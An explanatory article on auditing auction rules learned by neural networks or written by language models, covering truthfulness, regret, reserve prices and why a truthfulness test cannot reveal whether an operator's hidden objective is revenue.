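# Auditing AI-designed market rules for hidden revenue objectives

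## Truthful auctions, reserve prices and what an auditor can see

Sellers use auctions when they do not know what buyers would pay. An auction's rules turn bids into an allocation (who gets what) and payments (who pays what). Economists call such a set of rules a mechanism. People used to write the rules by hand, but in online advertising researchers and platforms now also train models to set them. *EGA-V2* (2025), a framework for industrial advertising, trains its auction to bring in as much revenue as possible on the condition that no advertiser can gain by misstating its value. *DiffAuction* (2026) describes an auction for advertising in AI-generated images. To maximize its expected revenue, the platform learns a weight for each advertiser and an offset for each possible image configuration, and it fixes both before anyone bids.

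Revenue is the declared goal in both works. An operator could train the same kind of model but tell bidders, for instance, that the rules make the market efficient or give small advertisers a chance. Bidders and regulators would then want to know whether the rules in fact take money from participants. Here, a learned mechanism is one whose rules were produced by training a model on data. The stated objective is the goal the operator announces, and the rules have a hidden revenue objective if they serve an undisclosed aim of raising the operator's income. A hidden objective does not require a neural network. In the best-documented case, Google's ad auctions, people directed the tuning.

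A bidder's value for an item is the most it would willingly pay. Welfare is the winners' total value for what they receive, revenue is the sum of the payments, and bidder surplus is the value bidders receive minus what they pay. Welfare therefore equals revenue plus bidder surplus. If the same bidders win the same items, each extra unit of revenue reduces bidder surplus by one unit.

### First-price and second-price auctions

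*Networks and Markets*, Garg's Cornell Tech lecture notes, compares standard auction formats using one item and three bids of 10, 15 and 12. The highest bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but pays its own bid of 15 in the first and the second-highest bid of 12 in the second. If the bids equal the bidders' true values, welfare is 15 either way, but the winner keeps a surplus of 3 in the second-price auction and nothing in the first-price auction.

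So a first-price bidder has good reason to bid less than its value, which is called bid shading (the term also covers an intermediary that lowers the bid for the bidder). A bidder that values the item at $v$ and bids $x$ gains $v - x$ if it wins. Its probability of winning, $G(x)$, rises with the bid, so the best bid maximizes $(v - x)\,G(x)$. How much to shade depends on what the rivals do. Vickrey solved the case where $N$ bidders draw their values evenly from the same range in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), and found that each bids the fraction $(N-1)/N$ of its value. With three bidders and values between 0 and 20, the bidder who values the item at 15 bids 10. Against two rivals who follow the same formula, that bid wins about 56% of the time, for an expected gain of 2.81. A bid of 12 would win 81% of the time but gain only 2.43 on average, and a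 bid of 8 would gain 2.52.

The second-price auction makes this calculation unnecessary. If the highest rival bid is $B$, any bid above $B$ wins and pays $B$, and any bid below it loses and pays nothing, so a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not the price. When $B = 12$, the bidder who values the item at 15 gains 3 from any bid above 12 and nothing from a lower one. A bidder who values the item at 11 and bids 13 would win but pay 1 more than the item is worth to it. Bidding exactly one's value avoids both mistakes, whatever the others bid.

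Vickrey found that the two formats produce the same expected price, at least when bidders are alike, so the seller loses nothing on average by using the second-price rule. In the example, the winner pays 10 under the first-price rule, after shading its bid, and 12 under the second-price rule. If the rivals' values had been 3 and 4, the winner would still have paid 10 under the first-price rule, but only 4 under the second-price rule.

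### Truthfulness, participation and regret

To state this in general, write $v_i$ for bidder $i$'s value, $b$ for the list of all bids and $b_{-i}$ for everyone's bids except $i$'s. Let $x_i(b)$ be what $i$ receives (1 or 0 for a single item, or a probability of winning) and $p_i(b)$ what it pays. Its utility is

$$u_i(v_i; b) = v_i\,x_i(b) - p_i(b).$$

A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or truthful for short, if honest bidding is at least as good as any other bid no matter what the others do:

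$$u_i(v_i; (v_i, b_{-i})) \;\ge\; u_i(v_i; (b_i, b_{-i})) \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ b_i,\ b_{-i}.$$

It is individually rational if an honest bidder never ends up worse off for having taken part:

$$u_i(v_i; (v_i, b_{-i})) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ v_i,\ b_{-i}.$$

A trained model will often miss exact truthfulness by a little, so researchers measure the gap. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, represented an auction as a neural network and used regret for this purpose. Regret is the most a bidder could have gained by misreporting its value, with the other bids held fixed:

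$$\text{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{v_i'}\; u_i(v_i; (v_i', v_{-i})) - u_i(v_i; (v_i, v_{-i})).$$

In the first-price example, the bidder who bids its true value of 15 has a regret of just under 3, because a bid slightly above 12 would also have won. In the second-price auction its regret is zero. Dütting and colleagues average regret over the distribution of values. Apart from events of probability zero, this average is zero for every bidder exactly when the mechanism is truthful. A small positive average is weaker evidence of truthfulness. Under their bound, if average regret is 0.001, regret could still exceed 0.01 in as many as one auction in ten.

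Regret compares what a bidder got with what it could have got by bidding differently under the same rules. It doesn't measure how good those rules are for bidders, so a mechanism can charge a great deal and still have zero regret.

### What truthfulness forces, and what it leaves open

How much freedom does a seller have if it wants truthful rules? The standard answer goes back to Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). It covers single-parameter settings, those in which one number captures what each bidder cares about, and the sale of a single item is the main example. The University of Edinburgh's *Single-Parameter Domains* (2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the simplest version, for auctions in which losers pay nothing. Such a mechanism is truthful if and only if it meets two conditions:

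- The allocation is monotone: a bidder who wins with some bid would also win with any higher bid, given the same rivals.
- Each winner pays its critical value, the threshold its bid had to pass in order to win.

If a higher bid could lose where a lower one wins, a bidder with the higher value would bid the lower amount. If two winning bids led to different prices, everyone would submit the cheaper one, so the price cannot depend on the winner's own bid. If that price were above the critical value, a bidder whose value lay between the two would win but lose money by bidding honestly, and would do better to bid zero. If the price were below the critical value, a bidder with a value in between would lose the auction by bidding honestly and could profit by exaggerating. A first-price auction meets the first condition but not the second, because the winner pays their own bid.

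For allocations that come in fractions or probabilities, Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, write the payment as

$$p_i(b) = \int_0^{b_i} s \; dx_i(s; b_{-i}),$$

given that a bid of zero pays zero. The bidder pays for each increment of allocation at the bid level where that increment arrived. With a single item the allocation jumps once, from 0 to 1, and the integral is just the bid at which it jumps.

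Under the formula, the allocation determines the payments. An operator that wants more revenue while keeping the rules truthful therefore has to change who wins, and an auditor can look there for a hidden revenue objective.

A reserve price, the minimum at which the seller will sell, does this. It changes the allocation by leaving some items unsold, and it raises the critical value to the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. With a reserve of 14, the bidder who values the item at 15 pays 14 instead of 12 and still cannot gain by lying. Myerson proved that when bidders are alike and the distribution of their values meets a regularity condition, the auction with the highest expected revenue is a second-price auction with a well-chosen reserve. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the seller has no use for the item, the best reserve is 50, and with $n$ bidders the item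 goes unsold with probability $(1/2)^n$.

The reserve has its starkest effect when there is a single bidder, who would otherwise get the item for nothing. The reserve of 50 raises expected revenue from 0 to 25 but cuts the bidder's expected surplus from 50 to 12.5. Welfare falls from 50 to 37.5 because half the time nobody gets the item.

When bidders differ, the revenue-maximizing auction may even pass over the one with the highest value. For values spread evenly up to some ceiling, Myerson's auction ranks bidders by twice their value minus their ceiling. Suppose a small advertiser's values run from 0 to 60 and a large one's from 0 to 100. If the small one values the slot at 45 and the large one at 60, their scores are 30 and 20, and the small advertiser wins. An operator could present this as help for small bidders, and in that auction it is. But to beat a small rival at 45, the large advertiser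 must now bid above 65, and it pays 65 when it wins, whereas a plain second-price auction would have charged it 45. An auditor who saw only a few wins by small bidders could not tell whether the rule was meant to help them or to raise revenue.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of such a market can ask whether the rules are truthful, whether the operator follows the rules it announced, and whether the rules serve the stated objective. People tend to confuse these questions, but answering one doesn't answer the other two.

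Milionis and Pires work on the first question: how can participants who cannot see inside a mechanism check that it is truthful? Suppose they check, and it is. The auction with a reserve of 50 would pass with zero regret. If the operator had told bidders that the auction existed to put items with whoever values them most, the claim would still be false, since an efficient auction sells whenever some bidder values the item more than the seller does. (A seller who really could use the item at 50 would have an honest reason for the same reserve, which is part of what makes the third question hard.)

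Truthful auction rules don't protect bidders if the operator breaks them. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) gives an example in which the highest bid in a second-price auction is 10 dollars and the next is 5. The auctioneer poses as another buyer who bid 9, so the winner pays 9 instead of 5. Everything the winner sees is consistent with an honest auction. Vickrey had already worried about a "shill" of this kind, and suggested that bidders deliver their bids to a trustworthy third party who would certify them. An auction is credible if the seller cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. Nakamura and Okamoto (2026), in *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility*, define a departure from the rules as undetectable if what each bidder observes fits the announced rules for its own value and *some* possible values of its opponents.

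Formats that do well on truthfulness can do badly on this second question. In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2023) ask how many participants must pool their information for some group of that size to be able to detect any given deviation. Two are enough for a first-price auction, even though it invites shading. The winner knows its own bid and can detect an overcharge alone. If the item goes to the wrong bidder, that bidder and the rightful winner can detect the error together. A second-price auction can require all the bidders, because anyone missing from the group might have placed the bid that set the price.

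The third question is independent of the other two. In Vickrey's case of identical bidders, everyone in a first-price auction bids the same fraction below their own value, so the item still goes to whoever values it most. The auction is therefore fully efficient even though it is not truthful. An operator could also publish a first-price rule with a high reserve, follow it exactly, and still contradict its stated aim of efficiency whenever the item goes unsold.

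### Levels of access

What an auditor can learn depends on what it gets to see.

| Access | What the auditor has | What it still cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bidder's own records | That bidder's values, bids, wins and payments | Rival bids, so a false bid looks like a real one |
| Pooled bidder records | The same for several bidders | Bids from anyone outside the pool |
| Free queries to the mechanism | Allocation and payments for any bids it chooses to enter | Whether live auctions run on the same mechanism |
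| Full bid logs | Every recorded bid, allocation and payment | What other bids would have produced, and whether each bid is genuine |
| Weights with training data | The model itself and the data behind it | Whether the operator departs from the model's output in live auctions |

The first four are black-box audits, which use only bids, allocations and payments. The last is a white-box audit, which may also use the code and the training objective.

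The rows are not strictly ordered by how much each party can see, because a single bidder, at the bottom, knows its own true value and no outsider does. An auditor with complete logs sees only bids. In a first-price auction, bidders bid below their true values, so the auditor needs a theory of how far below before it can estimate welfare or bidder surplus. Free queries are the natural way to measure regret, since the auditor can change one bid and hold the rest fixed, which live auctions rarely allow. But Milionis and Pires point out that a single violation may occur at only one of a vast number of bid combinations, so they test whether a mechanism is close to a truthful one rather than certify that it is exactly truthful.

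*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) works at the level of the last row. It keeps the trained model's parameters fixed, breaks the internal states into a sparse set of features, attaches a testable description to each, and alters the features to see how the auction's outcomes change. But its incentive score comes from searching for profitable misreports by one bidder at a time, much as a black-box audit would. Inside access could help most with the third question. A network trained like *EGA-V2*, for revenue under a zero-regret constraint, and a network trained for welfare under the same constraint could both pass a truthfulness test, but an auditor could tell them apart immediately from the line of code that defines the training objective.

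## How a neural network learns the rules of an auction

Myerson's theory gives the revenue-maximizing auction for a single item. Economists still had no general solution for two bidders and two items almost four decades after Myerson's work, when Dütting and colleagues tried neural networks on the problem. Computer scientists had been working on it since 2002 by listing every possible combination of values and solving a linear program, but the number of combinations grows very fast. With two bidders, three items and five possible values per item, the linear program took 69 hours to run, while a neural network found a good auction in about nine hours.

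Economists call the neural approach differentiable economics. Every step from bids to revenue has to be differentiable so that the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each of the network's parameters would change the result. The algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to improve the result, and repeats both steps many thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, also trains most other neural networks.

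### RegretNet: revenue with a penalty for regret

RegretNet, the most general design by Dütting and colleagues, trains on simulated bidders. The designer supplies a distribution of values and draws a large sample from it (640,000 sets of values in their experiments). Nobody knows the correct auction, so the network can't learn from correctly labeled examples as an image classifier does. Instead, it takes the sampled values as if they were honest bids and produces an outcome, which the trainer scores.

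Two networks, trained together, determine the outcome. For each item, the allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder receives it. The network uses a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the seller can't promise the same item twice. One extra share is the probability that the item goes unsold. For each bidder, the payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1. The bidder pays that fraction of the expected value of its allocation, calculated from the values it reported. A bidder that reports honestly therefore never pays more than its expected value, however the training turns out.

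Truthfulness is harder, because it is a statement about every possible lie. For each bidder in each sampled auction, the trainer starts from some false bid, holds the rivals' bids fixed, and shifts the false bid 25 times in whatever direction raises the bidder's utility. The gain over honest bidding is its estimate of that bidder's regret. The trainer then takes one step on the network's parameters $w$ to reduce this loss, called an augmented Lagrangian:

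$$\mathcal{C}_\rho(w;\lambda) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i} p_i^w\big(v^{(\ell)}\big) \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,\widehat{rgt}_i(w) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \widehat{rgt}_i(w)^2$$

The first term is average revenue over the $L$ sampled auctions, with a minus sign because training minimizes the loss. In the second term, $\widehat{rgt}_i$ is bidder $i$'s average estimated regret and $\lambda_i$ is the penalty per unit of regret. The third term adds a penalty proportional to the square of regret, scaled by $\rho$.

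Why have two penalties? The squared one almost vanishes when regret is small. Suppose that, at the margin, the network can earn 2 extra units of revenue for each unit of regret it allows. With $\rho = 1$, the squared penalty balances that temptation only once regret has reached 2. A multiplier $\lambda_i$ above 2 outweighs it even at zero regret. The trainer doesn't know the right multiplier in advance, so every 100 batches it applies the update

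$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \lambda_i + \rho\,\widehat{rgt}_i(w),$$

which keeps raising the charge for as long as any regret remains.

The method works well in cases where the best possible rule is known from theory. For one bidder and two items, with each value spread evenly from 0 to 1, that rule offers either item for 2/3 or both for about 0.86, and earns 0.550 on average. RegretNet earned 0.554 with an average regret below 0.001. The regret figure comes from a larger search than the one used in training, with 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting bids, but even this search can miss the most profitable lie.

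### Menus that are truthful by construction

A second design, RochetNet, removes the need for a regret penalty, but it handles only one bidder. Its parameters form a menu in which each entry lists a probability of receiving each item and a price. One entry is always free and gives the bidder nothing. The mechanism picks the entry that would be best for a bidder whose values match the bid. Dütting and colleagues prove that this is truthful whatever the menu contains, because the bid cannot change the menu and an honest bid selects the bidder's favorite entry. The loss can therefore consist of revenue alone.

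The smallest case can be worked by hand. There is one item, one bidder whose value is spread evenly over $[0,1]$, and a menu with a single paid entry, the item at price $r$. The bidder buys if its value exceeds $r$, which happens with probability $1-r$, so the loss and its slope are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{revenue}}(r) = -r(1-r), \qquad \mathcal{L}'_{\text{revenue}}(r) = 2r - 1.$$

Gradient descent raises the price when it is below 0.5, where the slope is negative, and lowers it when it is above 0.5. From a starting price of 0.2, with steps of 0.1 times the slope, the price moves to 0.26, then 0.308, reaches 0.47 after ten steps and settles at 0.5. This is Myerson's reserve price (the 50 of the earlier example, on a scale of 0 to 1), although the training procedure did not use his result.

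If the price rises slightly, a sampled bidder who buys pays slightly more, and one who doesn't buy still pays nothing. If the trainer simply averaged these effects, it would push the price up to 1, because almost no sampled bidder is exactly at the point where a small increase loses the sale. RochetNet therefore replaces the bidder's firm choice with a softmax during training, so that a bidder whose value is just above the price buys with a probability that falls as the price rises. The firm choice returns after training, so the finished mechanism is exactly truthful.

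Wang, Jiang and Parkes (2024), in *GemNet*, extended menus to several bidders. A network produces each bidder's menu from the rivals' bids only, which keeps the argument for truthfulness intact. The new difficulty is that two bidders may pick the same item. Cutting back both of their shares would not do. One bidder's bid affects the other's menu, hence the other's choice, hence the size of its own cut, and it could then gain by lying. GemNet instead adds a penalty to the loss for promising more of an item than exists:

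$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{revenue} + \lambda_{\text{incomp}} \cdot \text{over-allocation}.$$

Training leaves a few clashes, which the designers remove afterwards by changing prices. They lay a grid over the possible bids. For each combination of rivals' bids on the grid, an optimization program finds the smallest total price change that makes the bidder prefer some feasible entry to every clashing one, whatever the bidder's own value. In the worst case, it raises all other prices so high that the bidder takes the free entry. A safety margin, based on how fast the network's output can change between neighboring grid points, extends the guarantee to all bids between them. For two bidders and two items, the plain version of each program had about 549,000 yes-or-no variables and took 2.7 hours to run. Shortcuts reduced this to 28 variables and about a second.

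With two bidders, two items and evenly spread values, GemNet earned 0.878 in revenue. Running a separate Myerson auction for each item earns 0.833. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price auction to several items and maximizes welfare, earns 0.667. RegretNet-style networks reached 0.908 but still had some regret.

Another comparison suggests that such extra revenue can come from bidders staying honest when they would gain by lying. In one of the few multi-bidder settings with a known optimum, no truthful auction can earn more than 12.740. GemNet earned 12.708 before its price adjustment and exactly 12.740 after it. RegretNet earned 12.805, above the truthful maximum, so part of its revenue seems to depend on that honesty.

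The adjustment changed both prices and revenue after training had ended, so anyone inspecting such an auction needs more than the trained weights to work out what bidders pay.

### Swapping the objective

Nothing in the one-bidder menu requires revenue as the goal. Expected welfare at price $r$ is the average value of the bidders who buy times the chance of a sale, or $(1-r^2)/2$. If the designer puts this in the loss instead, the result is

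$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{welfare}}(r) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r^2), \qquad \mathcal{L}'_{\text{welfare}}(r) = r.$$

The slope is positive at every price above zero, so gradient descent lowers the price until the item is free. The designer changed one line and kept the same menu, samples and training procedure. That change raises the bidder's expected surplus from 0.125 to 0.5, and both finished mechanisms have zero regret.

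A designer can also mix the two. With weight $\gamma$ on revenue and $1-\gamma$ on welfare, the training objective is $\gamma r(1-r) + (1-\gamma)(1-r^2)/2$, and it is highest at

$$r^* = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

A weight of 0.25 gives a price of 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 gives a price of 1/3.

Jeunen, Stavrogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn Auction Mechanisms via Gradient Descent*, built this flexibility into a framework at Amazon that they write accommodates "any objective that can be formalised into a loss function". In their running example, a platform ranks ads by a score, usually the advertiser's value $v_i$ for a conversion (such as a click or a sale) times the estimated probability $P_i$ of one. "Squashing" raises the probability to a power, so the score becomes $v_i P_i^{\alpha}$. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have kept it on top,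 so the auction is truthful for any $\alpha$ that does not depend on the bids.

In their example, three ads have values of 1.25, 1.00 and 1.50 and conversion probabilities of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.50. At $\alpha = 1$ the first ad wins and pays 1.20 per conversion, which brings the platform 0.90 on average. At $\alpha = 1.2$ the first ad still wins, but it pays 1.24 per conversion and the platform's average revenue rises to 0.93. Welfare is unchanged, but the winner's expected surplus drops from about 0.04 to 0.004. The allocation rule has still changed, as it must for the price to rise in a truthful auction. If the first advertiser had bid 1.22, it would have won at $\alpha = 1$ and lost at $\alpha = 1.2$. An advertiser who sees only its own wins and payments could easily mistake the higher price for stronger competition.

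In the main experiment, a small neural network chose $\alpha$ separately for each ad opportunity. Jeunen and colleagues trained it for revenue on logged auctions and tested it on others. It raised estimated revenue by 1.10% over a second-price auction, or by 1.25% when they added random noise during training to smooth the loss. Using a single $\alpha$ for all auctions raised it by only 0.01%. A network trained for welfare would have left $\alpha$ at 1, which already ranks the most valuable ad first. The revenue gains are offline estimates, made without live advertisers who could respond.

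### A weight between revenue and welfare

In *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) train auctions on an explicit mixture of revenue and welfare. They study auctions in which bidders want bundles, and their main case is a simulated sale of four takeoff and landing slots at Washington National Airport. Four airlines (JetBlue, Frontier, Spirit and Sun Country) bid for pairs of slots or for all four, with values estimated from fare and capacity data. They retrained the network with several weightings of revenue and welfare. The last column of the table below subtracts revenue from welfare.

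| Auction | Revenue ($ thousand) | Welfare ($ thousand) | Bidder surplus ($ thousand) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCG | 139 | 819 | 680 |
| Learned, revenue weight 0 | 150 | 814 | 664 |
| Learned, revenue weight 0.25 | 370 | 635 | 265 |
| Learned, revenue weight 0.5 | 376 | 625 | 249 |
| Learned, revenue weight 0.75 | 377 | 615 | 238 |
| Learned, revenue weight 1 | 391 | 418 | 27 |

Most of the harm to bidders comes from the first increase in the weight, from 0 to 0.25, which removes 60% of the airlines' surplus. An operator could still sincerely describe an auction with a weight of 0.25 as run mainly for welfare.

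Fairness has its own setting. Pham and colleagues measure it with the Jain index, which for bidder utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ is

$$J(u) = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i u_i^2}.$$

The fairness index equals 1 when every bidder gains the same amount and $1/n$ when one bidder gains everything. A penalty in the loss pulls the index toward a chosen target. With full weight on revenue and a target of 0.875, the trained auction reached 0.87, compared with about 0.25 for VCG. But welfare was \$379,313 and revenue was \$379,054, which left the four airlines \$259 between them. Revenue was only 4.3% lower than with a target of 0.25, because the index depends on how evenly the bidders' gains are split and not on their size. The paper cautions against putting full weight on revenue unless another constraint protects the bidders' surplus. An operator whose stated objective was fairness could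 accurately report an index of 0.87 while taking nearly all the value in the market.

### What remains of the weight after training

The weight is part of the training loss and is not stored in the finished network. The network contains only the parameters that turn bids into allocations and payments, so an outsider has to infer the weight from them.

In the one-bidder example, only a single price remains. Suppose the outsider sees a price of 1/3. Equal weights on revenue and welfare would produce this price if the bidder's values run from 0 to 1. A pure revenue objective would produce it if values run from 0 to 2/3, and a pure welfare objective would produce it if the seller could get 1/3 from using the item. To recover the weight on revenue, the outsider has to know both the distribution of values and what the item is worth to the seller.

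A larger auction gives the outsider more evidence, since it sets many prices instead of one, but the airport results suggest that this helps only up to a point. Someone with good estimates of the airlines' values could tell a weight of 0 from a weight of 0.25, because revenue more than doubles. Telling 0.25 from 0.75 would be much harder, because average revenue differs by only \$7,000, while at a weight of 1 it varied from one simulated auction to the next with a standard deviation of about \$78,000. Measured regret doesn't help, because Pham and colleagues found it was small at every weight.

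Choices made after training also affect how much revenue the auction raises. The airport network outputs probabilities, which must be turned into a schedule by lottery. The plain lottery brought in \$391,000 on average but sometimes sold nothing. A variant that redraws until at least one airline wins brought in \$536,000, or 37% more, from the same network. Pham and colleagues note that their regret figures do not cover the lottery stage. An auditor who found a revenue weight of 0.25 in the training code would still not know how much money the auction was taking.

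An and Du (2026) review learned rules for auctions, voting and AI training in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*. They describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, which determine how much each party's interests count, whether or not anyone intended this. They list auditing learned mechanisms as an open problem.

### A learned auction in use

The best-documented deployment of a neural auction is at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. *Neural Auction* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, called Deep Neural Auction. For each page view, one network summarizes the competing ads, and a second combines that summary with each ad's features and bid to compute the ad's ranking score. The second network is built so that the weights on the bid are always positive, so a higher bid can never lower the score. Each winner pays the smallest bid that would have kept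 its slot.

The objective is again a weighted sum, here of revenue, clicks, conversions and the value of goods sold. The platform sets the weights and, according to the paper, may adjust them to suit its business strategy. From January 25 to February 8, 2021, Alibaba ran the system on 1% of its traffic, or about a billion auctions. The system raised the click rate by 11.6% and the conversion rate by 31.3% over a hand-written formula that also balances several goals. Revenue per impression was held level, so the benefit went to users and advertisers. In offline tests, the team covered the full range of trade-offs, including putting all the weight on revenue.

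As at the airport, the incentive test is little help in determining which weights the platform chose. The team tried four objectives: revenue alone, and three that weighted revenue and something else equally. In every case, an advertiser that misreported could save at most 0.12% of its payment on average without losing its slot. In a comparable auction where winners pay their own bids, it could save 13% to 22%.

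Truthfulness also has a narrower meaning in this paper, which assumes advertisers who want as much value as possible and care about price mainly as a limit. An advertiser who weighs value against payment can still gain by bidding less than a click is worth to it. Say the top slot brings 100 clicks and the second 90, a click is worth 10 to the advertiser, and its rivals bid 8 and 1. An honest bid of 10 wins the top slot at 8 per click, for a gain of 200. A bid of 7 wins the second slot at 1 per click, for a gain of 810. An auditor therefore has to check what kind of bidder a platform's claim of truthfulness assumes before relying on it.

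### Language models as mechanism designers

Language models can write auction rules as ordinary code. In *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025) ask a model for a short Python function, score the resulting auction by simulation, and give good functions back to the model to build on. Hand-written code around the function enforces truthfulness. For example, if the model's allocation rule would let a winning bidder lose by bidding more, the surrounding code raises the winner's price to the bid above which that bidder always wins.

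In the first test, the function had to score a single bidder's value $v$, given the distribution $F$ of values and its density $f$, and the highest non-negative score won the item. One early candidate from GPT-3.5-Turbo simply returned $v$, which amounts to the efficient second-price auction. Revenue was the measure of success, however, and after about 200 rounds the model arrived at

$$v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)},$$

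For values spread evenly from 0 to 1, Myerson's formula for the revenue-maximizing auction is $2v - 1$. This is negative below 0.5, so it implies the same reserve price of 0.5 that gradient descent found. GPT-4o and other stronger models gave the formula within one or two rounds, evidently from memory, and could explain it. When the researchers deleted the sentence "You are a mechanism design expert" from the prompt, GPT-4o went back to searching step by step.

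The objective is as easy to replace here as in a neural network. In another experiment, the researchers used the same loop but scored functions by how much of the payments they returned to the bidders. The resulting functions, however, are much easier to read than a neural network. An economist who saw the formula above in a platform's code would immediately recognize a revenue objective, because an efficient auction does not need the term subtracted from $v$.

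Liu and colleagues also use the method to translate neural auctions into code. They train a RegretNet, then score each candidate function by how closely its outputs match the network's on the same bids. This requires only inputs and outputs, so an auditor who can freely query a platform's mechanism could try it without seeing the weights. The resulting code only approximates the network, and may match it on typical bids but differ on rare ones.

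## Reserve prices: how a truthful auction can serve a hidden revenue objective

With one item and bidders who are alike, the efficient auction and the revenue-maximizing auction usually differ only in the reserve price. Reserve prices are therefore the simplest example of why a test of truthfulness cannot uncover a hidden revenue objective.

Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have independent values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Without a reserve, the winner pays the lower value, which averages 1/3. The higher value averages 2/3, so the winner keeps an average surplus of 1/3. Now suppose the seller sets a reserve of 0.5.

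| Values | Probability | Average price, no reserve | Average price, reserve of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both below 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | No sale |
| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 0.5 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Expected revenue rises by a quarter, from 1/3 to 5/12. In half of all auctions, the item now sells at exactly 0.5, which more than makes up for the quarter of auctions in which it doesn't sell. Total bidder surplus halves, from 1/3 to 1/6. The seller gains only half of what the bidders lose. The other half, an average of 1/12 per auction, is the value lost when items go unsold.

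Honest bidding is still each bidder's best choice, as with any fixed reserve. Regret is zero whether the reserve is 0, 0.5 or 0.9, so an auditor cannot infer from zero regret which reserve the seller chose or why.

The same holds for more elaborate auctions. *Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues at Google, 2018) describes an auction that starts from an existing set of reserves. Buyers who did well in earlier rounds pay a fee in exchange for a lower reserve in later ones. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the auction is dynamically incentive compatible, meaning it is also truthful over time, because today's bids do not worsen a bidder's later terms. The proof works for any starting reserves, and they call themselves "agnostic" about whether those reserves maximize revenue or a combination of revenue and welfare. In simulations on real advertising data,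 one version earned 17% more than a second-price auction with standard revenue-maximizing reserves. Buyers could have increased their utility by less than 0.2% by turning down the discounts.

### What a reserve price reveals about the objective

To see whether an auditor could infer the objective from the reserve itself, suppose the seller gives up an amount $c$ when it sells, perhaps because it could have used an advertising slot for its own products. Let $\lambda$ now be the seller's weight on welfare and $1-\lambda$ its weight on revenue, with $c$ subtracted from both welfare and revenue whenever there is a sale. In the two-bidder auction, consider raising the reserve slightly, from $r$ to $r + dr$.

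With probability $2r(1-r)$, one bidder's value is above the reserve and the other's is below it, so the winner pays $dr$ more. This counts only toward revenue, since a payment moves money without creating value. With probability $2r\,dr$, the higher value lies between $r$ and $r + dr$, and the increase loses the sale. Revenue and welfare then both fall by $r - c$. At the best reserve the gain and the loss cancel:

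$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 2r(1-r) = 2r\,(r-c) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \frac{c + 1 - \lambda}{2 - \lambda}.$$

The factor $2r$ cancels. With more bidders, a different common factor would cancel in the same way, so the formula holds for any number of bidders. When $c = 0$, it gives the same prices as the one-bidder menu trained on a mixture of revenue and welfare.

A reserve of 0.5 fits a seller that wants only revenue and gives up nothing by selling ($\lambda = 0$, $c = 0$). It also fits a seller that wants only welfare and gives up 0.5 by selling ($\lambda = 1$, $c = 0.5$), and every mixture with $c = \lambda/2$, such as equal weights on revenue and welfare with $c = 0.25$. Bidders win the same items at the same prices in all these cases, so no amount of data on wins and payments in this one market could distinguish these sellers.

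The most direct extra evidence is what happens to unsold slots. If they stay empty, $c$ is close to zero, and a reserve of 0.5 points to a pure revenue objective. If the operator regularly fills them with something worth 0.5 to the operator, the same reserve is efficient. The auditor needs records of how unsold slots were used, because an operator with a hidden revenue objective has an incentive to overstate $c$.

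An auditor could also look at how the reserve moves with demand. If values run from 0 to some ceiling $h$ instead of 1, the formula becomes

$$r = \frac{c + (1-\lambda)h}{2-\lambda}.$$

When the ceiling doubles from 1 to 2, the revenue seller raises its reserve from 0.5 to 1, while the welfare seller leaves it at 0.5. Two markets with the same $c$ and different known ceilings are enough to recover $\lambda$. Different reserves for different bidders in the same auction are suspicious for a related reason: what the seller gives up by selling a slot usually doesn't depend on who buys it. (It can, for example if one advertiser's ads drive users away.)

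Changes in the reserve over time are harder to interpret. If the seller's value for the item changes and only the seller knows it, a reserve that honestly reflects that value will look random to buyers. *Never Say Never* (2022), a paper on auctions with loss-averse buyers, gives this as one explanation for secret reserves.

### How sellers learn reserves from past bids

Sellers rarely know the distribution of values, so they estimate it from past bids, or skip that step and search for the reserve that would have earned the most on them. Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii (2016), in *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices*, also at Google, study the search when each bidder has its own reserve. There are two ways to apply such reserves:

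- A lazy auction picks the highest bidder first, and sells only if that bidder meets its reserve.
- An eager auction first removes everyone below their own reserve, then picks the highest remaining bidder.

If three bidders bid 7, 5 and 3 and face reserves of 8, 1 and 2, the lazy auction sells nothing, while the eager auction sells to the second bidder for 3. Both formats meet the two conditions for truthfulness.

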